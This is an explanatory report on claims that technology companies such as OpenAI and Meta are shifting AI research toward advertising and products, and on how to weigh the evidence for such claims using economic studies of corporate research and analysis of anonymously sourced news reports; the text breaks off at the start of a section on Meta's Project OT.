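# Reports that companies are moving AI research toward advertising and products, and how to evaluate them

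## What it means to say that research has been redirected

A company redirects AI research when it shifts researchers, computing power, research goals or reporting lines from open-ended research toward products that earn money. Reporters and departing employees have claimed that several large technology companies have done this. The evidence often comes from sources whom the reporter knows but does not name, as in a February 2026 report about OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The companies seldom publish the figures that would confirm or refute the claims. Outsiders care about these claims because a handful of companies now do much of the research on the most capable AI systems, including safety research, which aims to make the systems less likely to cause harm. A change of priorities inside one company can therefore affect which questions anyone studies.

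### Labs, product teams and the money behind them

A corporate research lab is a unit inside a company whose staff choose questions for their scientific value, without having to deliver a product from each project. Examples include Microsoft Research and Meta's FAIR, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun cofounded. Managers judge a product team by the use or revenue of something the company sells or funds with advertising. Suppose a lab researcher and a product engineer both work on models that learn from video. The researcher might ask whether a model can learn the physics of falling objects from footage alone, and would count a clear negative answer as a result. The engineer might ask whether the model can predict which clip a viewer will watch next, and would drop any method that didn't increase viewing time.

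Journalists also call whole companies, such as OpenAI, "AI labs". These companies employ salespeople and product engineers as well as researchers, so a claim about "the lab" may concern any of them.

Researchers and product teams both need compute, the processing power of the chips that train, test and run AI models. Some of it goes to experiments and training new models, and some goes to running finished models to answer users' requests. The same chips can often do either job, so the two uses compete.

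A research lab rarely sells anything itself, and its budget comes from the rest of the company. At Meta, that money comes almost entirely from advertising, which brought in $63.06 billion of the company's $64.60 billion in revenue (about 98 percent) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Q3 revenue soars 26% to $64.6B, net income surges 264%* (2026). Google depends less on advertising. ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) puts Google's advertising revenue at $82.0 billion for the same quarter, roughly 64 percent of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. Cloud computing brought in another $30.7 billion, and its revenue rose 103 percent in a year while advertising revenue rose 10.6 percent, according to Infobae's *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en el tercer trimestre* (2026).

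AI products can also reduce the advertising revenue that funds them. The trade outlet AdExchanger attributed a slowdown in Google's search advertising mostly to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Google now sells advertisements inside AI Mode in more than ten markets. Microsoft, which earns most of its money from software subscriptions and cloud computing, has begun placing advertisements in the AI answers of its search engine, Bing.

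Before OpenAI introduced advertising, its income came from subscriptions and sales to businesses. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once described advertising as an undesirable last resort, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test in January 2026, and the first advertisements appeared in February. Only people on the free version and on Go, an $8-a-month plan, see them. The commercial reason is that more than nine in ten users bring in no subscription money. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) summarises press reports that about 100 million people, or 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it.

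Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that in December 2026 Friar, the company's finance chief, put the business at $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion before the holidays. *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, adds that she scaled up the higher figure from sales on a single day, Cyber Monday, November 30. Even that rate comes to only $750 million a quarter, while OpenAI's total revenue in the third quarter was about $10 billion. OpenAI also had an operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter, so investors, as well as customers and advertisers, pay for its research.

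Dependence on advertising gives a company a motive to redirect research, but it is weak evidence that the company has done so, because the same income can fund long-term work. A company with Meta's revenue can afford a lab that doesn't have to deliver products. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) described both immediate and longer-term returns to investors. It credited its AI spending with "substantial incremental advertising revenue" already, through better recommendations among other things, and warned that its spending on Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that now houses its AI work, would take longer to pay off.

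### Five separate claims

A headline such as "Company shifts AI research toward ads" may mean that the company moved people, moved compute, changed the lab's goals, restricted publication, or placed the lab under a product executive, and any of these can happen without the others.

A claim that a company has redirected people means that it has moved researchers from the lab to product teams. Two dated staff lists would confirm this if the same researchers appeared in the lab on the earlier list and in a product team on the later one. Matching accounts from several of the researchers would come close. Lists showing that the researchers had stayed where they were would refute the claim, even if the product team had doubled, since the company may have hired the new staff from outside. The start of advertising in ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that researchers have moved. OpenAI needs staff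 to sell advertisements in some 90 countries, but the size of that staff doesn't show where they worked before.

A log of chip-hours by project at two dates would be the decisive evidence of whether a company has redirected compute. The claim is true if chip-hours moved from research to serving customers or to product features, and false if research kept both its hours and its share of the total. The same chip-hours could support opposite conclusions depending on how the company classifies the training of its next commercial model, which one manager might record as research and another as product development.

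A company can change its research goals without reassigning any staff or chips. For example, it might tell a team that studied how models reason to make a chatbot's answers cheaper to produce. That change would show up in planning documents and promotion criteria, but not in staff lists or chip logs. The goals have changed if managers used to approve projects on scientific merit and now ask which product will use the result, but not if the criteria and the mix of approved projects are the same as before. A chief executive's speech about the mission is poor evidence either way, because it doesn't oblige anyone to choose particular projects.

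A company can restrict publication without redirecting its research, since it may do more open-ended research than ever and keep the results from its competitors. Reporters treat secrecy as a sign of redirection because companies have most reason to hide what they expect to sell. A written rule that adds an approval step or a delay, together with finished papers that the rule held back, would confirm a restriction. Evidence that neither the rule nor the proportion of finished papers made public had changed would refute it. A drop in the number of papers is not enough to confirm a restriction, because a lab also publishes less when it shrinks or its projects slow down.

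The reporting line is the easiest of the five to check and the least informative about anyone's daily work. An organisation chart confirms the claim if the head of the lab answers to an executive responsible for products, and refutes it if the head answers to a research chief or directly to the chief executive. But a chart can be ambiguous. *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025) describes a reorganisation at Meta that put four groups (research, training, products and infrastructure) under the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Wang oversees both product managers and scientists, while the research group has its own chief scientist, so whether the lab "now reports to a product executive" depends on whether Wang counts as one.

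### Layoffs, cancelled projects and moves the other way

Redirection, unlike a layoff, keeps people at the company and changes their work. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported that a reduction in May had affected about 8,000 employees. At the end of September its headcount was 66,775, 15 percent lower than a year earlier. Neither number separates researchers from other employees. A layoff in a lab is evidence of redirection when the company reopens the same posts on the product side.

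The end of a project is just as ambiguous. Researchers abandon ideas that fail and problems that another group has solved first. If they and their chips then move to another open question, research has not been redirected. A delay is not clear evidence of redirection either. According to 聯合新聞網, Friar said in December that OpenAI would hold back a model it did not consider ready, and that slowing work on its most advanced models would save little compute. On her account, a slower pace would free few chips for products.

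Companies also move resources away from products. Meta expects the losses of Reality Labs, its division for headsets and smart glasses, to narrow from $18–19 billion in 2026 to around $15 billion in 2027 as it shifts investment toward "other priority areas, primarily AI". Meta did not specify whether the money will go to researchers or to teams that build AI features for Instagram. A count of moves from research to products should also include moves toward research, because otherwise every company that reorganises often will appear to be redirecting its research.

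### Share and amount

Whether a company has cut research can depend on whether we measure research's share of resources or the amount it receives. Suppose a company has 10 units of compute and gives research 60 percent, or 6 units. A year later it has 30 units and gives research 40 percent, or 12 units. Research's share has fallen by a third, but its compute has doubled, while compute for everything else has grown from 4 units to 18. If a researcher tells a reporter that management cut research by a third, and a spokesperson replies that research has twice the compute it had, the researcher is right about the share and the spokesperson is right about the amount.

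A smaller share means less compute for research only if the company's total compute grows too slowly to make up for it. In this example, the total would have to reach 15 units for research to keep its original 6, because 40 percent of 15 is 6. If the company had grown from 10 units to 12, research would have ended the year with 4.8 units, and both its share and its amount of compute would have fallen.

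Suppose the lab also grew from 100 researchers to 300. Its total compute has doubled, but compute per researcher has dropped from 0.06 units to 0.04, again by a third. Each researcher waits longer for chips than a year ago, so even an honest, well-placed insider may describe a cut and give a misleading picture of the total.

The share of compute that goes to research is a better guide to a company's priorities than the amount, but the amount better indicates how much research the company can do. Companies are now adding compute so quickly that a lab could lose much of its share and still have more chips every quarter. Meta's capital spending, much of which goes to data centres and chips, came to $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Alphabet's came to $51.4 billion.

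For staff, the opposite can happen when a company shrinks. Meta's total headcount fell by 15 percent in a year. If a lab there had a tenth of the employees at the start and stayed the same size, it would now have nearly 12 percent, and a spokesperson could truthfully say that research had become a larger part of the company.

### Why outsiders see so little

Companies treat their internal division of staff and compute as confidential, partly because disclosing it would show competitors what they plan to build. In its October results, which are typical of what companies release, Meta told investors that its computing capacity gives it flexibility to divide resources among "model training, core business growth, and the development and support of new products", but gave no figure for any of the three. Financial statements report research and development spending, but that figure includes ordinary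 product engineering.

Team names are a poor substitute for figures on how much research a company does. When Meta folded its entire AI organisation into Meta Superintelligence Labs, thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers became part of a unit with "Labs" in its name. An outsider who counted the staff of Meta's "labs" before and after would have found an apparent surge in research, even if Meta had run no new experiments. A company can also give a research group a product name without changing its work.

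Individual jobs can also combine research and product work. In the same reorganisation, the investor Nat Friedman took charge of "product and applied research". A person in such a group may spend the morning on a training method of interest to the whole field and the afternoon fitting it into an app. Unless the company records hours by purpose, even its managers could not say exactly how much research that person does.

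Outside experts have to rely on interpretation. Goldman asked two analysts about Meta's reorganisation. Daniel Newman of the Futurum Group liked the company's prospects because it "isn't as dependent on the research end of its business" and uses AI to attract more daily users. Mike Proulx of Forrester was certain that Meta wanted to build "the best and most powerful AI models, period". They were commenting in the same week, and neither cited a figure for researchers or compute.

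## Economic theory and studies of why firms cut or redirect research

Economists have asked since at least the 1950s why a profit-seeking company would pay for open-ended research, and more recently why so many large companies have cut it back. Their work can show which circumstances give managers a reason to redirect research and what large companies did in those circumstances, but not whether a particular report about Meta or OpenAI is true. Most of the evidence concerns American companies between 1980 and 2015, before today's AI companies reached their current size.

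### Why a company keeps only part of the value

Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) describe the basic problem, which is that other firms can use the knowledge research produces without paying for the research. Suppose a project costs $10 million and its results are worth $30 million in total, but the company captures only $8 million of that. The company would lose $2 million, so a manager who answers to shareholders will turn the project down, even though it would leave society $20 million better off. Patents help when the result is a device or a process. They help much less when it is a general finding, such as why a class of materials conducts electricity, because scientists usually publish such findings.

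The loss is greater when the other users are competitors. A company is no worse off if a firm in an unrelated industry uses a finding it paid for, but a direct rival can use the finding to improve a competing product and take away customers, reducing the company's profits.

Nelson also explained why some companies have more reason than others to do open-ended research. Nobody can predict where such research will lead, so a company with many lines of business is more likely to have a use for whatever its scientists find. A company that sells its side businesses to concentrate on one market gives up part of its reason to do research.

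### Measured output, freedom and pay

A company may neglect research that would repay its cost because of how it rewards its staff. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, time spent on the other costs the employee money, so a larger bonus draws more time away from it. The employer may do better to pay a flat salary or to give the two tasks to different people, for example by setting up a separate research lab without sales targets.

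*The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) summarises a study of the points system IBM used to reward its scientists. From 1989, scientists had to earn between 25 and 50 percent of their points through patents. Patenting rose sharply, and IBM issued far fewer technical disclosures, which contained incremental research findings. IBM was also making its research units more commercial at the time, so the points system may not have been the only cause.

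*Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein, 2008) models when an employer gains from telling scientists what to work on. Scientists like to choose their own problems, so an employer who assigns their work must pay them more. Say that directing a team to work on a particular step costs an extra $5 million in pay and raises the chance of completing that step from 25 to 50 percent. Late in development, when success means a product worth $100 million, the better odds are worth $25 million on average, so the employer gains by directing the team. Early on, when success yields only a promising idea worth $8 million, the better odds are worth $2 million on average, so the employer should let the team choose its own work. The model compares universities with companies, but the reasoning applies equally to a lab and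 a product team within one company.

Scott Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, looked for this difference in pay among biologists with doctorates. Comparing job offers made to the same person, he found that employers who gave scientists more freedom to take part in open science, for example by publishing, tended to offer lower wages. If AI researchers have similar preferences, a company that takes away this freedom must raise their pay or accept that some will resign, even if it does as much research as before.

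### The decline in publishing after 1980

Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi measured how far companies had withdrawn from research by matching more than 4,000 listed American companies to 452,297 scientific articles published between 1980 and 2006. Each article had at least one author who worked for one of the companies, and every company had spent money on research and development and held at least one patent. Among companies that published articles, the average number per year fell by roughly 60 percent over the period. The average number of patents about doubled.

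Much of the fall came from new companies that published little or nothing. To find out whether individual companies were also publishing less, the economists compared each company with its own past. Among companies that had already published in the early 1980s, the number of articles fell by about 25 percent in a decade, from roughly 19 a year to 14. The decline was mainly in the most prestigious journals, while the number of articles in the least-cited quarter of journals barely changed. IBM's articles fell from 1,212 in 1992 to 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

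Companies might have done as much research as before and kept more of it secret. An earlier version of the study, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2015), *Killing the Golden Goose?*, tested this by comparing how much companies published in basic and applied science journals. A company that wanted to hide useful findings from competitors would first stop publishing in applied journals, which are closest to products. Instead, publishing fell in basic journals. The test is helpful but incomplete, since only about 40 percent of the articles appeared in journals that the economists could classify.

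They also asked whether research had become more expensive or less useful to the companies that did it. Higher costs should raise the value of a company's existing research, because it would be more expensive to replace, while a decline in usefulness should lower it. In the 2015 version, which used a smaller sample, a company with 10 percent more publications had a stock market value about 0.7 percent higher in 1980 and only 0.2 percent higher in 2007. For patents, the figure rose from 0.7 to 1.8 percent. Acquirers also came to pay less for the publication records of the firms they bought.

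Science remained as useful as before, since new patents continued to cite it at the same rate, but large companies relied more on universities and start-ups to produce it. Arora and colleagues cite a survey of American firms in which 49 percent of those that had innovated between 2007 and 2009 said their most important new product originated outside the company.

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, tested the effect of rivals directly. Their data, described in a 2020 manuscript of the paper, cover 3,807 American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. To measure how much a company used its own science, they counted how often its patents cited its own articles. They also counted how often competitors' patents cited those articles, giving more weight to competitors whose products overlapped more with the company's.

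Companies published more when their own inventions used their science and less when competitors' inventions did. On average, each additional citation from a competitor was associated with about 0.21 fewer articles a year, and each additional citation from the company's own patents with about 0.33 more. A promising field could attract both research and competitors, which would hide the negative effect of competitors on research. To account for this, the economists used differences in state tax credits, which change how much competitors invent for reasons unrelated to the field's promise. They still don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

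Rivals' use of companies' science has grown faster than the companies' own use. The two were about equally common in 1990, but by 2015 citations by rivals were twice as likely, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). In their manuscript, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer report that rivals' citations rose by about 350 percent and companies' own by about 150 percent. They estimate that this change could account for up to 40 percent of the fall in corporate publications. That figure is probably too high, because they multiplied these large increases by estimates that hold only for small changes. If the effects compound, as their statistical model assumes, the same estimates imply that publications would have fallen by only about 13 percent, compared with an actual fall of around 60 percent relative to sales.

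Official statistics show a similar trend. Research fell from over 31 percent of American companies' research and development spending in 1985 to about 20 percent in 2008, then stayed near that level, although total spending grew over those years.

### Earnings targets and share offerings

Managers of listed companies have another reason to cut research. It usually counts as an expense in the year they pay for it, so a cut raises that year's profit, while any harm appears years later. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*. About 80 percent said they would reduce discretionary spending, such as research and development, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value.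 The first question grouped research with other expenses, so some of the 80 percent may have had only advertising or maintenance in mind. The survey also didn't check what the executives had actually done.

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) examines companies' actual behaviour. It compares companies that completed a public offering with companies that withdrew theirs after filing a registration statement, the document the US securities regulator requires before a company sells shares to the public. Simply comparing companies before and after they list would mislead, because many list just after a breakthrough and would probably have innovated less afterward anyway.

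The companies that withdrew might have been weaker to begin with. To account for this, Bernstein used movements in the NASDAQ index in the two months after each filing. When the market falls in those months, more companies withdraw, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their research. He also checked whether similar movements at other times also predicted how innovative the companies became, and they didn't.

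Bernstein found that going public reduced the average number of citations to a company's patents by about 40 percent over the next five years, while the number of patents stayed the same. His 2011 working paper had put the decline at 50 percent. He concluded that newly listed companies moved toward more conventional projects. Stanford GSB (2013), the business school where he worked, reported that inventors at these companies were about 18 percent more likely to leave and that the quality of remaining inventors' patents fell by 48 percent. The companies also bought outside technology. Within five years, acquired patents made up almost a third of their patent holdings and were better than the patents they produced themselves.

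This result could arise without stock markets making managers short-sighted, because a company with fresh capital may sensibly turn from inventing products to selling them. Bernstein found some support for the view that managers avoid risky projects to protect their careers, but other work suggests that listing also has commercial benefits. *The Effects of Going Public on Firm Profitability and Commercialization Strategy* (Larrain, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison in 16 European countries. It found that companies that completed an offering became more profitable, sold more per employee and expanded into more countries. A company could make these gains while making fewer important discoveries.

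Bernstein's findings are relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic as they turn to public stock markets. But the offerings in his study date from 1985 to 2003, and almost a third of the abandoned ones were from 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. The 40 percent figure is an average over many companies and can't predict what any one company will do.

### Bell Labs and the telephone monopoly

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, is the best-known example of a great corporate lab that declined. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947, when AT&T ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 to settle an antitrust case. In 1996 it spun off Bell Labs as part of Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment.

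One explanation for the decline is that AT&T lost the monopoly that had made research worthwhile. While it controlled the network, any improvement in cables or switches saved it money across the whole country, and no rival telephone company could use the same discovery to take its customers. Regulators also let it recover research costs through telephone charges. A 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T license its existing patents but also kept it out of most other businesses, so firms that used the transistor in radios and computers took few sales from it. After 1984 AT&T had to compete for long-distance customers and controlled a smaller part of the network, so it could expect a smaller return on the same discovery.

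Evidence from an earlier period fits this account. According to *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, large companies in industries with few competitors were especially likely to invest in research in the 1920s and 1930s because they could keep more of the benefits. But the loss of a monopoly can't explain the whole decline of corporate research, because publishing also fell among European companies and among chemical, electronics and semiconductor companies that had never had a monopoly like AT&T's.

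Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher, offered another explanation in 1995, in a passage that Arora, Belenzon and Sheer quote. He thought competitors had become much faster at building on each other's discoveries. Xerox had photocopying research almost to itself around 1950, when it brought the first machines to market. When IBM scientists announced in the 1980s the discovery of materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, other groups, including Bell Labs, made important further discoveries within weeks. On this view, AT&T would have earned less from its research even if it had kept its monopoly.

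### The case for keeping research close to products

Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi describe a tradeoff in separating scientists from the rest of a business. Scientists tend to be more productive when they can choose their problems and work in the open, as they would at a university, but an isolated lab can end up doing work the company doesn't need, which leaves it with few defenders when budgets shrink. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer found that companies published more when their most valuable patents cited their own science, and concluded that to justify paying for research, managers have to show that it is useful to the company.

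Work on products can also lead researchers to problems they would not have thought to study. In the early 1930s Bell Labs asked the engineer Karl Jansky to find out what caused the static on transatlantic radio telephone calls. He traced part of it to radio waves from the Milky Way, a discovery that helped found radio astronomy. Bell Labs didn't fund the larger antenna he wanted for further study because the signal was too faint to matter much for telephone calls.

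Some statistical evidence suggests that research benefits from contact with products. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer found that a company's articles cited by its own patents received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies' patents, compared with 0.1 for its other articles. Companies that accounted for an above-average share of the citations to their own articles also produced more publications and patents per dollar of research and development. But good research may attract users both inside and outside the company, whether or not the researchers had contact with products. Patent citations also don't measure the value of a result that changed how scientists think but didn't lead to an invention.

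AI researchers can learn from a product by seeing how people use it. Millions of users ask a chatbot for things that no test designer would think of, and some of its failures appear only in response to those requests. To learn from them, researchers need access to usage records and perhaps regular conversations with the engineers, but they do not need a product manager to choose their projects. A report that a lab has moved "closer to product" could refer to better access or to new control over projects, and only new control would count as redirecting research.

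### How far the findings apply to AI companies

AI research can reach customers much faster than research in most of the industries in these studies. A company profits most from a discovery between launching its own product and its rivals catching up. If competitors can copy a discovery within a year, a chemical company that needs five years to build a plant will have no lead left when the plant opens, while an AI company that can put a new training method into its chatbot within three months will have a nine-month lead. Speed therefore gives AI companies a stronger reason to fund research that they can use immediately. It doesn't help a project that will take five years to pay off if competitors can read about it in the meantime.

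Turning research into products faster also gives managers more reason to direct the work. In the model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, an early idea has little value because many uncertain steps separate it from a product. An idea that can become a chatbot feature within months is worth more, so directing researchers is more likely to justify the higher pay they require in exchange for less freedom. An AI company could therefore increase its research budget while giving its researchers less freedom.

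The comparison of basic and applied journals is less informative for AI. A chemical company can publish a paper on the structure of molecules without revealing how it makes its products. In AI, a paper on a general training method may be as useful to a competitor as one about a specific product. An AI company that wants to protect its lead therefore has reason to withhold basic findings too, so a drop in its publications is weaker evidence of research cuts than it was for the manufacturers.

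Experiments at AI companies also compete with customers for chips, so research costs more in lost revenue as demand for a company's products rises. The company may then move chips away from research that it values as much as before. By the reasoning of Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, its existing research expertise should become more valuable in that case, so we would expect it to pay more to keep its researchers even as it gives them fewer chips. If it made little effort to keep them from leaving, that would suggest it had come to value the research itself less.

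The largest technology companies have raised their research and development spending in recent years, contrary to what the decline of earlier corporate labs would suggest. Nelson's argument about breadth offers one explanation. Google, for example, can use a better language model in its search engine, advertising, cloud services and phones. Competition may be another explanation. It reduces the profits that pay for research, but it may also lead a company to see innovation as its only way to stay ahead. Economists have found conflicting evidence on which effect is stronger.

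An essay that Caixin (2019) published in Chinese translation doubted that hiring machine-learning experts would revive corporate research. It argued that quick gains, such as those from better auctions or advertising, could temporarily hide how hard it is for a profit-seeking company to manage long-term research. It also noted that such hiring had seldom created entirely new markets, though chatbots have since become one. The doubt about long-term research is harder to dismiss, because reported research and development spending includes product engineering and can rise even if most of the new money goes to work with a quick return.

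## Reports that rest on unnamed insiders

Companies don't disclose how they divide chips and staff, so much of what outsiders hear about shifts toward advertising and products comes from employees who talk to reporters on condition of anonymity. The reporter can ask how they know, but the reader sees only a phrase such as "people familiar with the matter", which could describe an executive who sets the budget or an engineer who heard about it from a colleague.

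### What a reader can check

Coverage of Meta's reorganisation in spring 2026 shows how much a reader can learn from the wording alone. In April, Bloomberg published a memo in which Meta announced that it would lay off 10 percent of its staff. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the story to the American broadcaster NPR (*Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*, 2026), so readers could take the plan as fact. A month later, NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) added that another 7,000 employees would move to AI projects, citing one person who lacked permission to speak publicly. Reuters had already reported the move from a memo, but NPR said it had not verified that story. Meta's spokesperson, Erica Sackin, would not say which teams were growing or shrinking.

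Two news organisations had reported the transfers, but they may not have had independent sources. NPR's source might have given Reuters the memo, or might have read the Reuters story. Neither story showed that any of the 7,000 were researchers.

The number of sources means little until the reader knows which claim they support. A story can quote a dozen people on the mood in a company but only one on the claim in the headline. What each source could see also matters. A researcher knows whether a manager refused her own request for chips, but only someone who handles all the requests knows whether refusals have become more common.

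A document gives the reporter a date and exact wording, and makes it harder for a source to exaggerate. But the document may be a draft, or one of several options that executives were considering. The company's response also needs close reading, because a spokesperson can confirm that a plan exists without confirming its size, or can deny something the reporter never claimed. Later stories strengthen the original only if their reporters have found another witness or document.

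### Ten employees on OpenAI's priorities

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to improving large language models, the systems that generate ChatGPT's answers. Ten current and former employees described the shift. The Financial Times did not say how many of them still worked at OpenAI or which teams they came from, and it cited no document. The Irish Times published the full story as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*.

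A story based on ten insiders is unlikely to rest on one person's grievance or misunderstanding, but employees who feel badly treated have the most reason to talk. If 50 of a company's 500 researchers are short of chips in any given year, a reporter looking for such people could find ten even if the company's priorities had not changed. The ten accounts would be much stronger evidence if some came from teams that had gained from the reported shift.

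The Financial Times attributed only the general claim to all ten insiders, and attributed the details to smaller or more vaguely described groups, who may or may not have been among the ten.

The most specific allegation concerns computing power, which OpenAI researchers request from top executives as "credits". "Multiple people close to the company" told the Financial Times that in recent months executives had often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or had granted them too little to test their ideas. People who made such requests would know whether their own had been refused, but not whether refusals had become more common, and the newspaper gave no figures. Refusals would also rise if OpenAI hired researchers faster than it added chips.

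People familiar with the matter also said that the teams behind Sora and DALL-E, OpenAI's video and image generators, felt neglected and short of resources because executives thought their work less relevant to ChatGPT. This account describes how the teams felt but doesn't include the size of their budgets. It is also poor evidence that OpenAI was giving up research for products. The company had released both generators to the public, so favouring ChatGPT over them could mean favouring one product over another.

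The claim with the weakest support is that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the past year. It came from one person, and the Financial Times did not name the projects, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI abandoned promising research or stopped work that had failed. Other people said OpenAI had reorganised teams around the chatbot, again without details.

Together, these accounts are fairly good evidence that OpenAI was concentrating on language models. They are weaker evidence that it was redirecting research toward products, because a company can also do open-ended research on language models. One person familiar with OpenAI's research told the Financial Times that the company now treated language models as an engineering problem and was making large gains by adding compute and data and improving its algorithms, and that original research had become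 "quite tough". These comments describe a change in the kind of research OpenAI favoured, and perhaps in how much freedom researchers had. None of the claims concerned advertising, although OpenAI was introducing ads in ChatGPT at about the same time.

### What Mark Chen's reply answers

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account on the record. He said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of the company's compute and investment, and that hundreds of projects begun by researchers themselves were exploring long-term questions "beyond any single product".

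Chen was better placed than most employees to know the totals, and he made the claim under his own name. But he gave no figures, and he had an obvious interest in reassuring researchers and investors. If he was right, OpenAI had not abandoned long-term research, and it would be wrong to conclude from the story that ChatGPT now used most of the company's chips.

Chen's reply does not refute the claim about refused requests, because he and the researchers could both have been telling the truth. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute and gave 60 to foundational research, with 40 for language models and 20 for everything else. If executives then raised the language-model share to 55 and cut the rest to 5, foundational research would still receive a majority of the compute, but researchers outside language models would have lost three-quarters of theirs. Chen did not say how much of what he called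 foundational research concerned language models.

He also didn't say whether research's share had fallen. His statement that it "continues" to take the majority would be true even if its share had dropped from 80 percent to 55. His figure of hundreds of projects doesn't help much, because it would also count any project whose team has too few chips to test its idea.

Chen's reply, as the Financial Times quoted it, did not address Sora, DALL-E or the projects that had supposedly ended. That doesn't mean he was admitting the claims about them were true. He may not have known the story would include those claims, or the newspaper may have printed only part of what he said.

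### Jerry Tworek and the dispute over continual learning

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on "reasoning" models, left the company in January 2026 after seven years. The Financial Times listed him among senior staff who had left over the change in strategy, along with Andrea Vallone, who worked on model policy, and the economist Tom Cunningham. Tworek himself said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

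He was mainly interested in models that could keep learning from new data without losing what they had already learned. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders had refused his requests for more compute and staff, and that this had led to a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. They said he left because OpenAI would not fund a long-term project.

Other people familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing design, built around language models, was more promising. If so, the refusal may have been an ordinary research decision. Even in a lab with no products to sell, a chief scientist with limited chips would have to turn down some proposals, including good ones from senior colleagues.

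Both explanations could be true. Commercial pressure may have left fewer chips for speculative work, forcing Pachocki to reject an idea he would have allowed when compute was less scarce. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know where the compute that Tworek asked for went instead. The case is weak evidence of redirection if Pachocki gave it to another team working on a long-term question, and much stronger evidence if it went to product features or to answering users' requests. The Financial Times reported neither, and Tworek's own statement fits both explanations. His departure confirms that he found OpenAI a poor place for the work he wanted to do, but not why.

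### Six hundred research posts at Meta

In May 2026, the technology site TechBytes made a more dramatic claim about Meta with far less support. It said that Meta was cutting about 600 research-heavy positions at FAIR and its generative AI labs, and that the labs would replace exploratory research with "Product-Oriented AI Engineering", with an emphasis on running models on users' own devices and coordinating several AI agents. If true, this would be an unusually clear case of redirection, because both the staff and the goals of the labs would have changed.

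Tech Jacks Solutions' *Meta AI Restructuring Targets FAIR and GenAI Labs* repeated the claim but warned that it came from a single outlet and that neither Meta nor a major news organisation had confirmed it.

The number is suspicious because Meta had confirmed cutting roughly 600 AI jobs in October 2025, according to Associated Press' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025). Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) had named FAIR among the affected units. TechBytes may have confused those cuts with the layoffs of May 2026. Old stories do resurface as new ones. For example, one website uses a heading with the words "Latest Updates 2026" for its copy of Roth's *Meta is axing 600 roles across its AI division*, which The Verge published in October 2025.

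A matching number and a matching lab don't prove that the claim was recycled. Meta laid off about 8,000 people in May, and 600 of them could have been AI researchers. But Tech Jacks Solutions also put the company-wide cut at roughly 20 percent, twice the figure Meta had confirmed. News Anyway's *Meta Engineer Laid Off After 13 Years Describes a Company Transformed* (2026) says that the layoffs and the 7,000 transfers together affected about 20 percent of employees, so someone seems to have counted the transfers as layoffs.

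Other evidence is mixed. News Anyway cites a CNBC report that Meta would spare teams working on AI infrastructure, on making money from AI, and on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many uses. That is hard to reconcile with deep cuts to the generative AI labs, though FAIR might not have counted as a protected team. Geo News' *Meta to cut 8,000 jobs on May 20* seems to list FAIR researchers who had not transferred to an applied engineering group among the employees at risk, but the wording is garbled and the list has no source, so it adds very little evidence.

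Public records could help check the claim. California requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs, and R&D World found at least 318 of the October 2025 job losses in one such notice. Geo News cites notices for May 2026 that cover 198 jobs at two sites, far fewer than 600, but Meta may have filed others. Unless a notice or memo identifies the research posts, readers have no good reason to believe that Meta cut 600 of them in May.

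### A plan that Meta did not carry out

Nobody has confirmed the TechBytes claim. By contrast, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation published in August, draws on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on conversations with more than 20 people. It describes Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, under which AI systems would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees and smaller human teams would supervise the systems.

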